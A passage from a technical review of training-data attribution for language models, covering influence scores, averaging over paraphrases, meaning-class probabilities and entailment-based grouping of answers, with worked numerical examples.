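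Kim and colleagues acknowledge that five question-answering benchmarks and seven formats are a small sample, that JSON is the only format in its class, and that they chose the classes themselves. They dispute the claim that gradients identify skills, but not that LESS works, since examples in the right format often do improve benchmark scores. They also point out that Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues studied how pretraining documents influence text that a model generates. Kim and colleagues instead compared pairs of fine-tuning examples, using raw gradients without an inverse Hessian.

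Their definition of content matters even more for tracing a claim, because it refers to the kind of task, such as school mathematics, rather than a particular fact. The average between two datasets covers 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 involve the same question. If those 64 pairs had a cosine of 0.3 and all the others had 0, the average would be less than 0.005. Two versions of one question could therefore have quite similar gradients without affecting the result much.

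The answers also contain little content. If the answer is "True", the prompt contains the entire claim, but the loss covers only the answer. When the model generates a sentence about bread and starch, the scored text includes the words of the claim.

### Facts and style in separate models

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* is more relevant to generated text because it traces whole sentences that its Wikipedia and Gutenberg models generated. The researchers chose Wikipedia for the factual test because its style is mostly uniform, so attribution would have to rely on facts.

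However, a uniform style does not remove shared phrases. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the model wrote that it was a civilization "centered on the city of Rome". The method gave its highest score to a passage from a Wikipedia outline of ancient Rome that contains this exact phrase, and the phrase contributed more to that score than any other part of the passage. Since the passage also supports the claim, the example cannot show whether the method found it by its wording or by its content.

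The baselines provide a partial answer. Gecko is a model that turns texts into vectors, which are used to find passages with similar meaning. On Wikipedia, one training step on Gecko's top-ranked passage changed the probability of the model's sentence by 44%, far less than a step on the top passage from BM25 or the gradient method. On literature, Gecko's top passage had the largest effect, at 128%, compared with 76% for BM25's. So the passages with the most similar words had the largest effect on factual sentences, although this measure favours shared wording.

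The literary example does not separate style from subject. The prompt came from a novel by Edward P. Roe, and both Gecko and the gradient method found battle scenes from that novel. The most influential tokens in the gradient method's passage included "I", which reflects the first-person narration, but also "flag" and "bullets", which reflect the subject. The researchers confirmed their rankings by retraining without the top passages, but only for four samples from the literary model and not for the factual rankings.

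### Scale, training data and the meaning of form

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. In small models, Grosse and colleagues and Kreer and colleagues both found that the highest-ranked passages share tokens with the answer. Wang and colleagues found a link by topic in an even smaller model, but the original text ranked around 146th for the rewritten story. The texts ranked above it could have matched the story's wording, so these findings don't contradict each other.

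The kind of training data explains more. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern throughout pretraining, but they varied only the model, and their examples were still test questions with very short answers. A pretraining document may be hundreds of tokens long, with only a few related to the format of an answer. Their result therefore applies most directly to choosing fine-tuning examples or tracing an answer back to them.

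A chatbot's answer can depend on both kinds of data. In the bread example, fine-tuning may have taught the model to reply in one plain sentence, while an article in the pretraining corpus taught it about starch. Measuring influence on the string would credit both, but the fine-tuning examples would explain the answer's format but not its claim.

The studies also use "form" and "content" to mean different things. Form can mean shared tokens, the order of phrases, the answer format or an author's style. Content can mean a theme, as in the Hal passage, a topic or a kind of task. Finding where a claim came from is a narrower problem than any of these, and only two of the results come close to testing it. Wang and colleagues' gradient methods ranked the source of a significant paraphrase around 32nd to 39th of 320,000, and Ruis and colleagues found supporting documents in the top 500 in about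 a third to a half of cases. Both results are far better than chance, but neither is good enough to justify relying on the top of a ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues, who used controlled retraining in smaller models, similarly concluded that influential examples are relevant on average but do not always contain the property in question.

It is unclear whether influence scores shift from form to content as models grow. Grosse and colleagues saw this shift between models of 810 million and 52 billion parameters, but they judged it by reading passages and did not control for form. Kim and colleagues controlled for form and found that format dominated at every size they tried, but their largest model is a quarter of the size of Grosse and colleagues' largest. To settle the question, someone would have to vary wording and claims independently in pretraining documents, as Kim and colleagues did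 with formats and benchmarks, and score those documents with an inverse Hessian in a model of around 50 billion parameters.

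## Averaging the measurement over paraphrases

A document can get a high attribution score just because it shares words with the one answer the model happened to generate. One remedy is to score the same claim in several wordings. According to *Concept Influence*, using a single test example biases attribution toward similar wording, and an alternative is to measure the total loss over a set of examples. Paraphrase averaging does this with examples that all make the same claim.

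### The procedure

A person or another language model writes K rewordings, y₁ to y_K, of the model's answer y to the question x. For the bread answer, one might be "Bread keeps better on the counter because chilling makes its starch set faster".

The next step is to check that each rewording still makes the same claim in reply to the question, and to discard any that does not. This is necessary even when the paraphraser has clear instructions. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) told GPT-4o-mini to reword training examples without changing their meaning. In under 1% of cases, the model carried out an instruction in the text instead of rewording it. For example, it replaced a request to translate a German sentence with the English translation.

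The program then scores each remaining rewording by teacher forcing after the question, computes the gradient of its log-probability, and adds the K gradients into one vector. Dividing by K gives the gradient of the paraphrase-averaged measurement:

m̄(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(yₖ|x)

From here the procedure is the same as for a single string. Because a score is linear in the gradient of the measurement function, each document gets the mean of the K scores that separate queries would have given it:

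score(d, m̄) = (1/K) Σₖ score(d, log p(yₖ|x))

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) expresses the influence between two texts as the product of their summed token gradients, so the K rewordings only add more tokens to the answer's sum.

Averaging adds little computation because most of the work in attribution is processing the training corpus. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining, and a simple search would repeat this for every query. Ruis and colleagues found it practical to go through their sample of pretraining data only once. Averaging combines the K gradients into a single vector before the search begins, so it needs only one pass. It adds K − 1 gradient computations for short texts. Twenty rewordings of a twenty-word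 sentence total 400 words, fewer than many single training documents contain.

Keeping the K scores separate does not require K passes either. Grosse and colleagues compress the gradients of many queries, hold them in memory together, and compare each training gradient with all of them. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) instead stores the training gradients, which do not depend on the query, so that later queries can reuse them. Separate scores show how much a document's credit depends on the wording. In the lighthouse example, the ferry document (A) has a positive score for one wording and a negative score for the other, while the maintenance report (B) has a positive score for both. A score that changes sign between rewordings suggests that the document mostly affects the phrasing.

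Methods that scale gradients to equal length, such as TrackStar, can scale either the sum of the rewordings' gradients or each gradient before summing. Scaling the sum does not change the ranking, but scaling each gradient first can, because it keeps long or surprising rewordings from dominating the sum.

One can also reword the question and average over all question-answer pairs. This makes sense if the user wants to know which training data taught the model the claim in general. If she wants to know why the model gave this answer to her question, the reworded questions add the effects of prompts she never typed.

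### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose a training document contains the phrase "sets faster" and only one of ten rewordings uses it. The match raises one of the ten scores, so it raises the average by only a tenth as much. If the effects of wording on the scores are independent, averaging over K rewordings shrinks their typical size by a factor of √K, so sixteen rewordings reduce it to a quarter.

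Averaging over more rewordings does not shrink effects that all of them share, such as the paraphraser's style. In Hinterleitner and colleagues' example, GPT-4o-mini turned "Can brain cells move?" into "Are brain cells capable of moving?" and "The question is relatively broad" into "The inquiry is quite extensive". If it habitually picks longer and more formal words, formal documents will score slightly higher on almost every rewording.

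Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the answer format either. Kim and colleagues corrected their cosines by treating each example's gradient as a signal common to its dataset plus independent noise, and datasets with similar formats matched more strongly after the correction. Averaging over paraphrases that are all single plain sentences could strengthen the effect of that format in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues' examples asked different questions, while paraphrases also share a claim, and averaging strengthens the claim's effect too.

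Names are harder to vary, since any rewording of "Paris is the capital of France" has to refer to Paris and France. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each of a set of such facts, using a model trained on Wikipedia. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to equal length, because this gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Averaging would probably leave most of these sentences near the top, since every rewording contains the same names.

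Averaging could reduce the effects of style and format if the rewordings came from several paraphrasers and used several answer formats. Subtracting a wrong answer's score, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, might also help. If the same paraphraser rewords both the right answer and the wrong one, the subtraction should cancel much of the paraphraser's style but not the name that distinguishes the two answers.

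### Credit for the paraphraser's phrasing

The effect of the paraphraser can be written down exactly. Let q(y) be the probability that the paraphraser produces the wording y, and suppose that it produces only members of the meaning class C. As K grows, the paraphrase-averaged measurement approaches

Σ q(y) log p(y|x), over all y in C

Each log-probability is the sum of a content term and a wording term. The content term is the same for every member of C, so it comes out of the sum:

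log p(C|x) + Σ q(y) log p(y|x,C)

The remaining sum equals −H(q) − KL(q‖p(·|x,C)). H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how varied the paraphraser's wordings are. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice of wording is from the paraphraser's, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The model's parameters do not affect H(q), so its gradient is zero, which leaves

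∇m̄ = ∇log p(C|x) − ∇KL(q‖p(·|x,C))

The user wants the content gradient. The other term adds credit to a document that moves the model's phrasing toward the paraphraser's and subtracts credit from one that moves it away. Using more rewordings from the same paraphraser reduces the sampling error but not this bias.

In the lighthouse example, a paraphraser that uses both wordings equally often has q = (0.5, 0.5). The model's correct answers are "It runs on a tidal turbine" 75% of the time and "Tides power it" 25% of the time. Averaging equally over the two wordings gives document A a score of −0.0103 and document B, the maintenance report, 0.0433. This correctly ranks the maintenance report first, but the scores differ from the content parts, which are 0 for A and 0.0247 for B.

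The KL term accounts for the difference. Document A moves the model's split from 75/25 to 75.75/24.25, further from the paraphraser's 50/50, so the term subtracts 0.0103 from its content part. Document B moves the split closer, to about 73.5/26.5, so the term adds 0.0186 to its content part.

The bias can also rank documents in the wrong order. A third document, a leaflet about garden gadgets, might contain lines such as "Batteries power it" and "Sunlight powers it". If giving the leaflet more weight moves 0.02 of probability from "It runs on a tidal turbine" to "Tides power it", the probability of a correct answer stays at 0.400, so its content part is zero. But the leaflet's equal average is 0.0567, higher than the maintenance report's, because the paraphraser uses the short wording more often than the model does.

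### Equal weights and probability weights

An alternative to averaging the log-probabilities is to average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm:

log[(1/K) Σₖ p(yₖ|x)]

The gradient of this measurement is also a weighted sum of the K gradients, but each rewording's weight is its share of the rewordings' total probability, p(yₖ|x)/Σⱼ p(yⱼ|x). Averaging the log-probabilities with these weights, held fixed, gives the same gradient. The lighthouse figures differ slightly between the two versions only because they come from finite changes in probability, while an influence score uses the gradient.

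| Measurement | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled string only | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| Mean of logs, equal weights | −0.0103 | 0.0433 |
| Mean of logs, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.0002 | 0.0241 |
| Log of the mean | 0 | 0.0247 |
| Content term | 0 | 0.0247 |

In this example, C contains only the two wordings, so the log of their mean probability equals the content term minus log 2. Subtracting this constant does not affect the scores.

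With real answers, K rewordings cover only a small part of C, and their probabilities can differ enormously. If one rewording has a log-probability of −30 and another −40, the first is about 22,000 times as probable and gets almost all the weight. The log of the mean then behaves like a string measurement of the most probable rewording, which may well be the shortest one or the model's own sentence. Weighting an outside paraphraser's rewordings by probability can therefore bring back the dependence on wording that averaging was meant to remove.

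Equal weights avoid this, but they give more influence to rewordings that the model finds unlikely. A document that adds the same small amount of probability to both lighthouse answers raises the log-probability of "Tides power it" three times as much, because that answer is a third as likely. Ruis and colleagues use a weighting between the two. To compare answers of different lengths, they divide each score by the answer's information content (its negative log-probability). This would give "Tides power it" about half the weight of the longer lighthouse answer, but they did not design it for paraphrases, and it does not remove the KL term. That term disappears if the weights match the model's own distribution over the whole meaning class, but this requires samples from the model rather than from an outside paraphraser.

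### Tests with reworded text

No published study appears to have averaged attribution scores over paraphrases of a model's output, so nobody has shown how much averaging improves a ranking in practice or how many paraphrases it needs. Sindlinger and colleagues could have run a small test with their factual benchmark, which states every relation in three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". They counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer in all three, but they ranked the training sentences separately for each query.

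*Select or Project?* tests whether the gradient of a reworded text still points to the original, which averaging depends on. Hinterleitner and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword 988 prompt-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They compared the model's loss gradient on each reworded pair with its gradients on the original and on four other training examples that BM25 rated as similar, and checked whether the original had the highest cosine. They used raw gradients without a Hessian.

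The original came first in 99.3% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. The gradient of the word embeddings alone did equally well, which suggests that much of the match may come from individual words that paraphrasing leaves unchanged, such as names and technical terms. The answers were also long, with a median of 369 tokens, so a paraphrase shared plenty of material with its source.

Choosing among five candidates is also much easier than searching a corpus. The worst average rank that Wang and colleagues' gradient methods gave the source of a significant paraphrase was around 39th of 320,000. A text at that rank would still place above four randomly chosen texts more than 99.9% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, and the near-perfect score for five candidates is weak evidence of how accurate the top of a full-corpus ranking would be.

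Hinterleitner and colleagues also gave the reworded prompts to the model and used its new answers as queries. The original then ranked first in only 21.8% of cases, barely better than chance. Using only the most useful parts of the gradient raised this to about 36%, but they chose those parts by the same measure of accuracy, so this figure is probably optimistic. The gradients may still have worked, because the model can answer a reworded prompt differently from the training example, and that example may have had little effect on the new answer. But someone tracing a chatbot's answer has this kind of query, whereas the high score came from rewordings of the training text itself. Averaging over paraphrases of the chatbot's answer cannot link it to the original example if the two were never connected.

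Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, came closer to averaging. They wrote five versions of the prompt template for each of five benchmarks and left the questions and answers unchanged. For school mathematics, one version begins "Solve the following math problem" and another begins "Work through the problem and give the answer". For each version, they used LESS to select the top 5% of a pool of fine-tuning examples. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 48% for LLaMA-2-7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B-Base, so two selections typically shared about 65% and 57% of their examples.

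So changing only the instructions replaced more than a third of the selected data. For one benchmark, in which a model picks the best ending for a passage, the overlap measure was only 23% and 18%. Rewording the answer as well might change the selection more, since the loss is computed on the answer.

Gu and colleagues used these versions to choose a layer of the network rather than to average the query. For each layer, they measured the gradient's average size and how much it varied between versions, then picked a layer where the gradient was large but stable. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network. They ranked the pool using only that layer's gradients, then combined this ranking with a separate model's ranking by similarity of meaning.

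This raised the overlap measure to 58% and 49%. However, Gu and colleagues used the same five versions to choose the layer and to measure the overlap, so the gain may be smaller for new wordings. The more stable selection also may not be more accurate, because the five versions have the same answer format and could all lead to the same wrong examples. They did average the gradients over the five versions, but only to measure how far each version's gradient was from the average.

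## The probability of a meaning across the answers a model could give

A model that is equally likely to write "computer" or "PC" gives each string half the probability of the answer they both express. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, and use it to explain the low probability of "Whirlpool bath". This competition makes ranking by string probability favour answers that have few paraphrases. To check their explanation, they used a cause-and-effect test in which they could score the same sentence after each option, so that no two wordings competed. All the scoring methods did well in this setting.

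Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured the problem for each option as the total probability of its meaning class minus the probability of the option itself. That total is hard to compute because it requires a list of every synonym. But the missing probability must lie on strings outside the list of options, so it can't exceed what the options leave over. If "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

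They then showed the options in the prompt to gather the scattered probability onto them. With a lettered list and one worked example, each of six models put nearly all its probability on the options. This did not always improve accuracy. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B did best on a broad knowledge test when they put the least probability on the options, while FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 needed to see the options to do well.

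Wiegreffe and colleagues tested a change of prompt, not adding up the probabilities of a class while keeping the prompt the same. The drop in accuracy for some models suggests that rewriting a user's question as a lettered list, so that one letter represents the whole claim, can change which answer the model prefers. The attribution scores would then explain how the model picks a letter, and Kim and colleagues found that gradients follow that kind of format closely. Adding up the probability of the claim over all its wordings leaves the user's question unchanged.

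### The gradient of a meaning's probability

The measurement is the content term itself:

m(θ) = log p(C|x) = log Σ p(y′|x), over all y′ in C

A person or another model must decide which answers belong to C, and that decision must stay fixed as the parameters θ change. The next section explains how to make it.

The sum has too many members to write out, but its gradient is an average that one can estimate by sampling. The derivation starts from a general identity, which *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses to train models with discrete outputs: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to each string in the sum and dividing by p(C|x) gives

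∇log p(C|x) = Σ [p(y′|x)/p(C|x)] ∇log p(y′|x), over all y′ in C

The bracket is p(y′|x,C), the model's probability of producing the wording y′, given that its answer makes the claim. So the content gradient is the average of the ordinary string gradients over answers sampled from the model that are in C.

Each string gradient in that average is the sum of a content gradient, which is the same for every member of C, and a wording gradient, which differs. The wording gradients average to exactly zero:

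Σ p(y′|x,C) ∇log p(y′|x,C) = Σ ∇p(y′|x,C) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the wordings add up to 1, so raising the probability of one lowers the total probability of the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) uses the same fact for single tokens.

This removes the bias that an outside paraphraser introduces, but only if each wording keeps the weight the model gives it. Even answers drawn from the model can fail this condition. Many chat systems sample at a reduced "temperature", a setting that favours the most likely words, which gives common wordings too much weight, as a paraphraser who prefers stock phrases would. Removing duplicate answers gives rare wordings too much weight. Scaling each answer's gradient to the same length before averaging also disrupts the cancellation.

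An answer sampled from the model is one draw from this average. If the meaning classes do not overlap, a string measurement therefore equals the content gradient on average, with the wording term as noise. But the user has only one answer, and the noise in a single draw can be larger than the signal.

There is an equivalent form for p(C|x) without the logarithm. Let 1_C(y) be 1 if an answer y is in C and 0 otherwise. Over all the model's answers, right or wrong, the string gradients average to zero for the same reason as above, so

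∇p(C|x) = E[1_C(y) ∇log p(y|x)] = Cov(1_C(y), ∇log p(y|x))

The gradient is the covariance between making the claim and the direction that would make the answer more likely. If g_in is the mean string gradient of the answers that make the claim and g_out the mean for the others, then

∇p(C|x) = p(C|x) (1 − p(C|x)) (g_in − g_out)

Dividing the gradient of p(C|x) by p(C|x) gives the gradient of the log-probability, which still contains the factor 1 − p(C|x). Dividing by that factor as well gives the gradient of the claim's log-odds, which is g_in − g_out. Yu and colleagues applied this correction to single tokens, and here it is extended to a whole meaning.

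### The lighthouse example again

The lighthouse model splits its correct answers 75/25 between the two wordings. The table shows how each wording's probability changes, as a fraction of its present value, when each document is given extra weight. An influence score estimates this slope.

| Document | "It runs on a tidal turbine" | "Tides power it" | Average, weighted 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry document (A) | 0.010 | −0.030 | 0 |
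| Maintenance report (B) | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.025 |
| Garden leaflet | −0.067 | 0.200 | 0 |

The maintenance report ranks first with a score of 0.025, which agrees with the exact change in log p(C|x), 0.0247. The ferry document, which ranked first under the string measurement, scores zero. The leaflet about garden gadgets, which outranked the maintenance report when a paraphraser used both wordings equally often, also scores zero.

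The covariance form gives the same result. With more weight on the maintenance report, the total probability of the wrong answers falls from 0.600 to 0.590, a relative change of −0.0167. The difference between the two groups' relative changes is 0.025 + 0.0167 = 0.0417. Multiplying this by 0.4 × 0.6 gives 0.010, the rise from 0.400 to 0.410.

### From samples to a ranking

A program samples N answers to the user's question from the model at the ordinary temperature. A judge marks the answers that make the same claim as the answer the user received. The program then computes the gradient of each marked answer's log-probability, averages these gradients, and searches the corpus once with the average, as it would with a single string's gradient.

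As with paraphrases, the extra work is small compared with the search. A thousand answers as long as the one about bread total roughly 25,000 tokens. The judge has to read them all, but the program needs gradients only for those the judge marks.

Marking more answers reduces the wording noise. In the lighthouse example, the ferry document outranks the maintenance report only if every marked answer reads "It runs on a tidal turbine". The chance of that is 75% with one answer, 24% with five and 0.3% with twenty.

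A real search is harder because it compares hundreds of millions of documents rather than two. Averaging always leaves a small wording gradient, and in a corpus that large some documents will match it closely by chance. These can take up many of the top ranks even when the noise is small for a typical document. A simple precaution is to split the samples into two halves, rank the corpus with each, and trust only the documents that rank highly in both.

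### Claims that are rare or nearly certain

The user may have received an answer the model rarely gives. If the model makes the claim 2% of the time, 1,000 samples contain about 20 usable answers, meaning ones that make the claim, and usually between 12 and 29. Averaging 20 answers reduces the wording noise to about 22% of that in a single answer, and halving that noise would take 4,000 samples. With only 100 samples, the expected number of usable answers is two, and there is a 13% chance of none. A stricter judge leaves fewer usable answers, because the more detail an answer must share to count as the same claim, the rarer the claim becomes.

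Gradients estimated this way are generally noisy. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* cites a system that was trained with them to discover sentence structure and produced trees that agreed with one another about as little as random trees do.

One remedy is to sample from a distribution that produces the claim more often and correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to estimate how often random inputs lead a model to a particular unlikely token, where ordinary sampling may never find a case. That study samples inputs, but the same idea works for answers. One could add a hint to the bread question, such as "Mention what cold does to starch", and let r(y) be the probability of an answer with the hint in place. Each usable answer then gets the weight

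w = p(y|x)/r(y)

and the estimate is the weighted average of the gradients. Both probabilities come from teacher forcing, once without the hint and once with it.

The same weights would correct for an outside paraphraser if its probabilities q(y) were known. Both weightings in the previous section, equal and proportional to p(y|x), leave q(y) out. But the correction can make the average less reliable, because the weights are often very uneven. If one of twenty answers has a weight of 50 and the others each have a weight of 1, the average is about as reliable as an unweighted average of two answers. Answers that the hint makes impossible are never counted.

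For short answers, the program can instead add up the exact probabilities of the different strings it has found in C and differentiate the logarithm of that sum. This removes the noise from how often each string was sampled, but leaves out wordings that were never sampled. It works well when a few strings hold most of the claim's probability, which is rare for an answer of twenty words.

The program can also drop the tokens that follow the claim. Once a sampled answer's class is fixed, no continuation can change it, so the gradients of the remaining tokens average to zero. In the bread example, the program could stop at "Cold makes the starch firm up sooner" and drop the rest. This removes the noise from later wording without changing the average gradient, provided that the model does not go on to take the claim back.

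The opposite problem arises when the model almost always makes the claim. The factor 1 − p(C|x) then brings the true content gradient close to zero, but the wording noise in each sampled answer does not shrink. At p(C|x) = 0.98, the plain average over 980 usable answers would be mostly noise. The covariance form helps because it compares the answers that make the claim with the 20 or so that do not. If gradients vary about equally in both groups, this cuts the noise by a factor of about seven. The few answers that do not make the claim then limit the accuracy, so a claim the model makes 98% of the time is about as hard to trace through its log-odds as one it makes 2% of the time.

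In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives that one training question changes a model's expected performance in a single step by an amount proportional to √(α(1 − α)), where α is the fraction of correct answers among those the model sampled for that question. The question therefore has no influence if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

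### Degrees of similarity and the spread over meanings

Sorting answers into two groups loses information when some of them make only part of the claim. One can replace the yes-or-no verdict with a similarity s(y) between 0 and 1, which says how close an answer comes to a reference claim, and measure its expected value over the model's answers. The gradient has the same form as before:

∇E[s(y)] = E[(s(y) − b) ∇log p(y|x)]

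Any value of the constant b gives the same result on average, but setting b near the mean of s reduces the noise. If s is 1 for answers in C and 0 otherwise, the expected similarity is p(C|x).

This is the standard gradient for training a language model by reinforcement learning, with the similarity in place of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it for rewards that come from a model of human preferences, a unit test or a mathematical checker. It also notes that a single reward for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it, so every token in a sampled answer gets the same weight, and the words that matter stand out only after averaging over sampled answers.

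Every sample now counts, even when few of them make the whole claim. But the wording gradients cancel only if s has the same value for every wording of the claim. Suppose a similarity model scores "It runs on a tidal turbine" at 0.9, "Tides power it" at 0.7 and all wrong answers at 0. The ferry document then raises the expected similarity by 0.0006, because it moves 0.003 of probability to the higher-scoring wording. The maintenance report raises it by 0.0073, so it still ranks higher. It might not if the similarity model scored one phrasing much higher than the other.

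Someone might also ask which documents made the model sure of its answer. The quantity to explain is then the spread of its answers over different meanings, measured by the entropy H, the sum of −p log p over all meaning classes. *Semantic Uncertainty* uses an entropy of this kind to detect when a model is unsure. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the method approximates each class's probability by sampling answers and clustering them, and the approximation is noisy by nature. Its gradient is another weighted average over samples:

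∇H = −E[log p(C_y|x) ∇log p(y|x)]

where C_y is the class of the sampled answer y. The entropy can move in an unexpected direction. If all the wrong answers about the lighthouse count as one class, the maintenance report raises H from 0.673 to 0.677, because it brings the two classes closer to an even split. A document can teach a model the right answer and leave it less settled than before.

### Credit for suppressing rival answers

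Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, a document can make a claim more likely without containing anything about it. Suppose the lighthouse model gives the correct answer with probability 0.400, names a diesel generator with probability 0.400, and gives other wrong answers with probability 0.200. Suppose also that a harbour notice reports that the station's generator was scrapped, and that training on the notice lowers the probability of the diesel answers to 0.380. If all the other answers gain the difference in proportion to their probabilities, the correct answer rises to 0.413. The notice then scores 0.033, more than the maintenance report's 0.025, although it doesn't mention tides.

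Generic replies cause the same effect on a larger scale. Holtzman and colleagues point out that models often give a high probability to replies such as "I don't know". Fine-tuning examples that teach a model to avoid this reply would raise the probability of nearly every claim it could make, so they would appear to be sources of all those claims. One could avoid this by leaving out samples that make no claim and measuring a claim's share of the rest.

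Whether credit for the notice is a mistake depends on the question being asked. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for explaining the behaviour of systems trained by reinforcement learning, draws on work in philosophy and psychology which holds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. If a barn burns down, the oxygen in it was necessary but doesn't explain why that barn burned, because the neighbouring barns had oxygen too. The alternative the questioner has in mind determines which causes are worth mentioning.

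The measurement can include that alternative as log p(C|x) − log p(R|x), where R is the class of answers that make the rival claim. Its gradient is the mean string gradient of the samples in C minus the mean for those in R. With the diesel answers as R, the notice scores 0.084, which is reasonable because it does explain why the model produced "tide" rather than "diesel". With the remaining wrong answers as R, it scores zero because it raised the probabilities of C and R in the same proportion. This comparison only helps if someone can name the relevant rival and the model produces it often enough to sample. A document can also still score well by favouring the claim without stating it.

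### Published measurements over a model's own answers

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of training documents by log p(C|x). Work on attribution in language models has mostly measured a single string, even where researchers considered what to measure. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that some measurement functions work better than others and uses log-odds for its classification tasks, but uses the training loss for GPT-2. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* aims at causal influence rather than similar wording, but also measures a single generated sentence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies a distribution over training runs, not over answers.

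The closest published measurements come from reinforcement learning. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which records of a system's past attempts helped or harmed its learning. Their ideal target was the expected reward over the system's own behaviour, which becomes p(C|x) if the reward is 1 for making the claim C and 0 otherwise. They judged this target too noisy to use directly, so they took attempts from a frozen copy of the system and weighted the log-probability of each action by how much better than average the action had turned out.

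One study scored pairs of prompts and answers while training a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text, and removed the answers with negative scores, about half of the total. The model then surpassed the results of standard training in less than half as many rounds and roughly a quarter of the total running time. This shows that an average over sampled answers can give useful scores. However, the scored records were the model's own recent answers rather than documents people had written, and the target was a general quality of the text. The test measured whether training improved, not whether the highest-scoring records were the right ones.

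Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, addressed this by tracing a record's effect through later rounds of training, sampling from the final system's own behaviour. They retrained two simulated robots without subsets of the data, and their predictions had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results, against 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. An expected-value target can predict retraining better than chance, but these correlations are weak, and robot control tasks involve no differences in wording.

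*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) provides some evidence that the answers should come from the model itself. Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reply with the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". He built one target from the gradient of "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's own responses, and another from a reply he constructed with the word at the start. Over three training runs, the gradient of the trigger word had a cosine of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with the first target, and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 with the second. The target from the constructed reply was useless or worse, presumably because the word appeared in a different context. The experiment involved one word and no paraphrases, so it supports using the model's own responses but provides little evidence about averaging over a meaning.

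It also shows how unstable such measurements can be. Nautiyal tested whether the scores could distinguish responses containing the word from similar responses without it, after correcting for each response's probability under the model. In one case the result looked successful, at 0.624 where 0.5 is chance, but it fell to 0.526 when he repeated the test with new responses from the same model. He resampled the responses being scored, not the target, but a measurement that averages over sampled answers should also be repeated with a new sample.

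## Deciding when two answers mean the same thing

Averaging over paraphrases and adding up the probability of a claim both require a rule for which answers make the same claim. *Semantic Uncertainty* sorts a model's answers by meaning to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. An attribution study could use the same sorting to build the meaning class C.

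### Grouping answers by entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. For semantic entropy, two answers match if each entails the other. A small language model trained for this task labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" is a claim only when it follows a question such as "What is the capital of France?". It runs the model once in each direction, and the answers match only if both labels are "entailment".

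The program then groups the answers one at a time. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group and adds it to a matching group, or starts a new group if none matches.

The researchers labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question-answering datasets and found the judgements about 93% and 95% accurate. Accuracy fell to 61% on 100 judgements of answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, because many of those answers were nonsensical strings of words.

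Later studies have mostly replaced the small model with a general-purpose one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked whether one entails the other. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two kinds of judge on 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person sorted 100 answers to each question into groups. Where the answers had more than one meaning, both judges agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five answers by how the answers group by meaning. The automatic judge matched their agreed score exactly for 66 lists.

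When a claim is rare, even a 95% accurate judge can produce a class in which most answers don't make the claim. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled answers make the claim, and the judge is wrong on 5% of those and 5% of the rest. It would correctly mark 19 of the 20 but also wrongly mark 49 of the other 980, so most of the 68 marked answers would make some other claim. The errors probably aren't spread this evenly, because near misses are harder to judge than unrelated answers. A person can check 68 marked answers in a few minutes.

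### Answers that add detail

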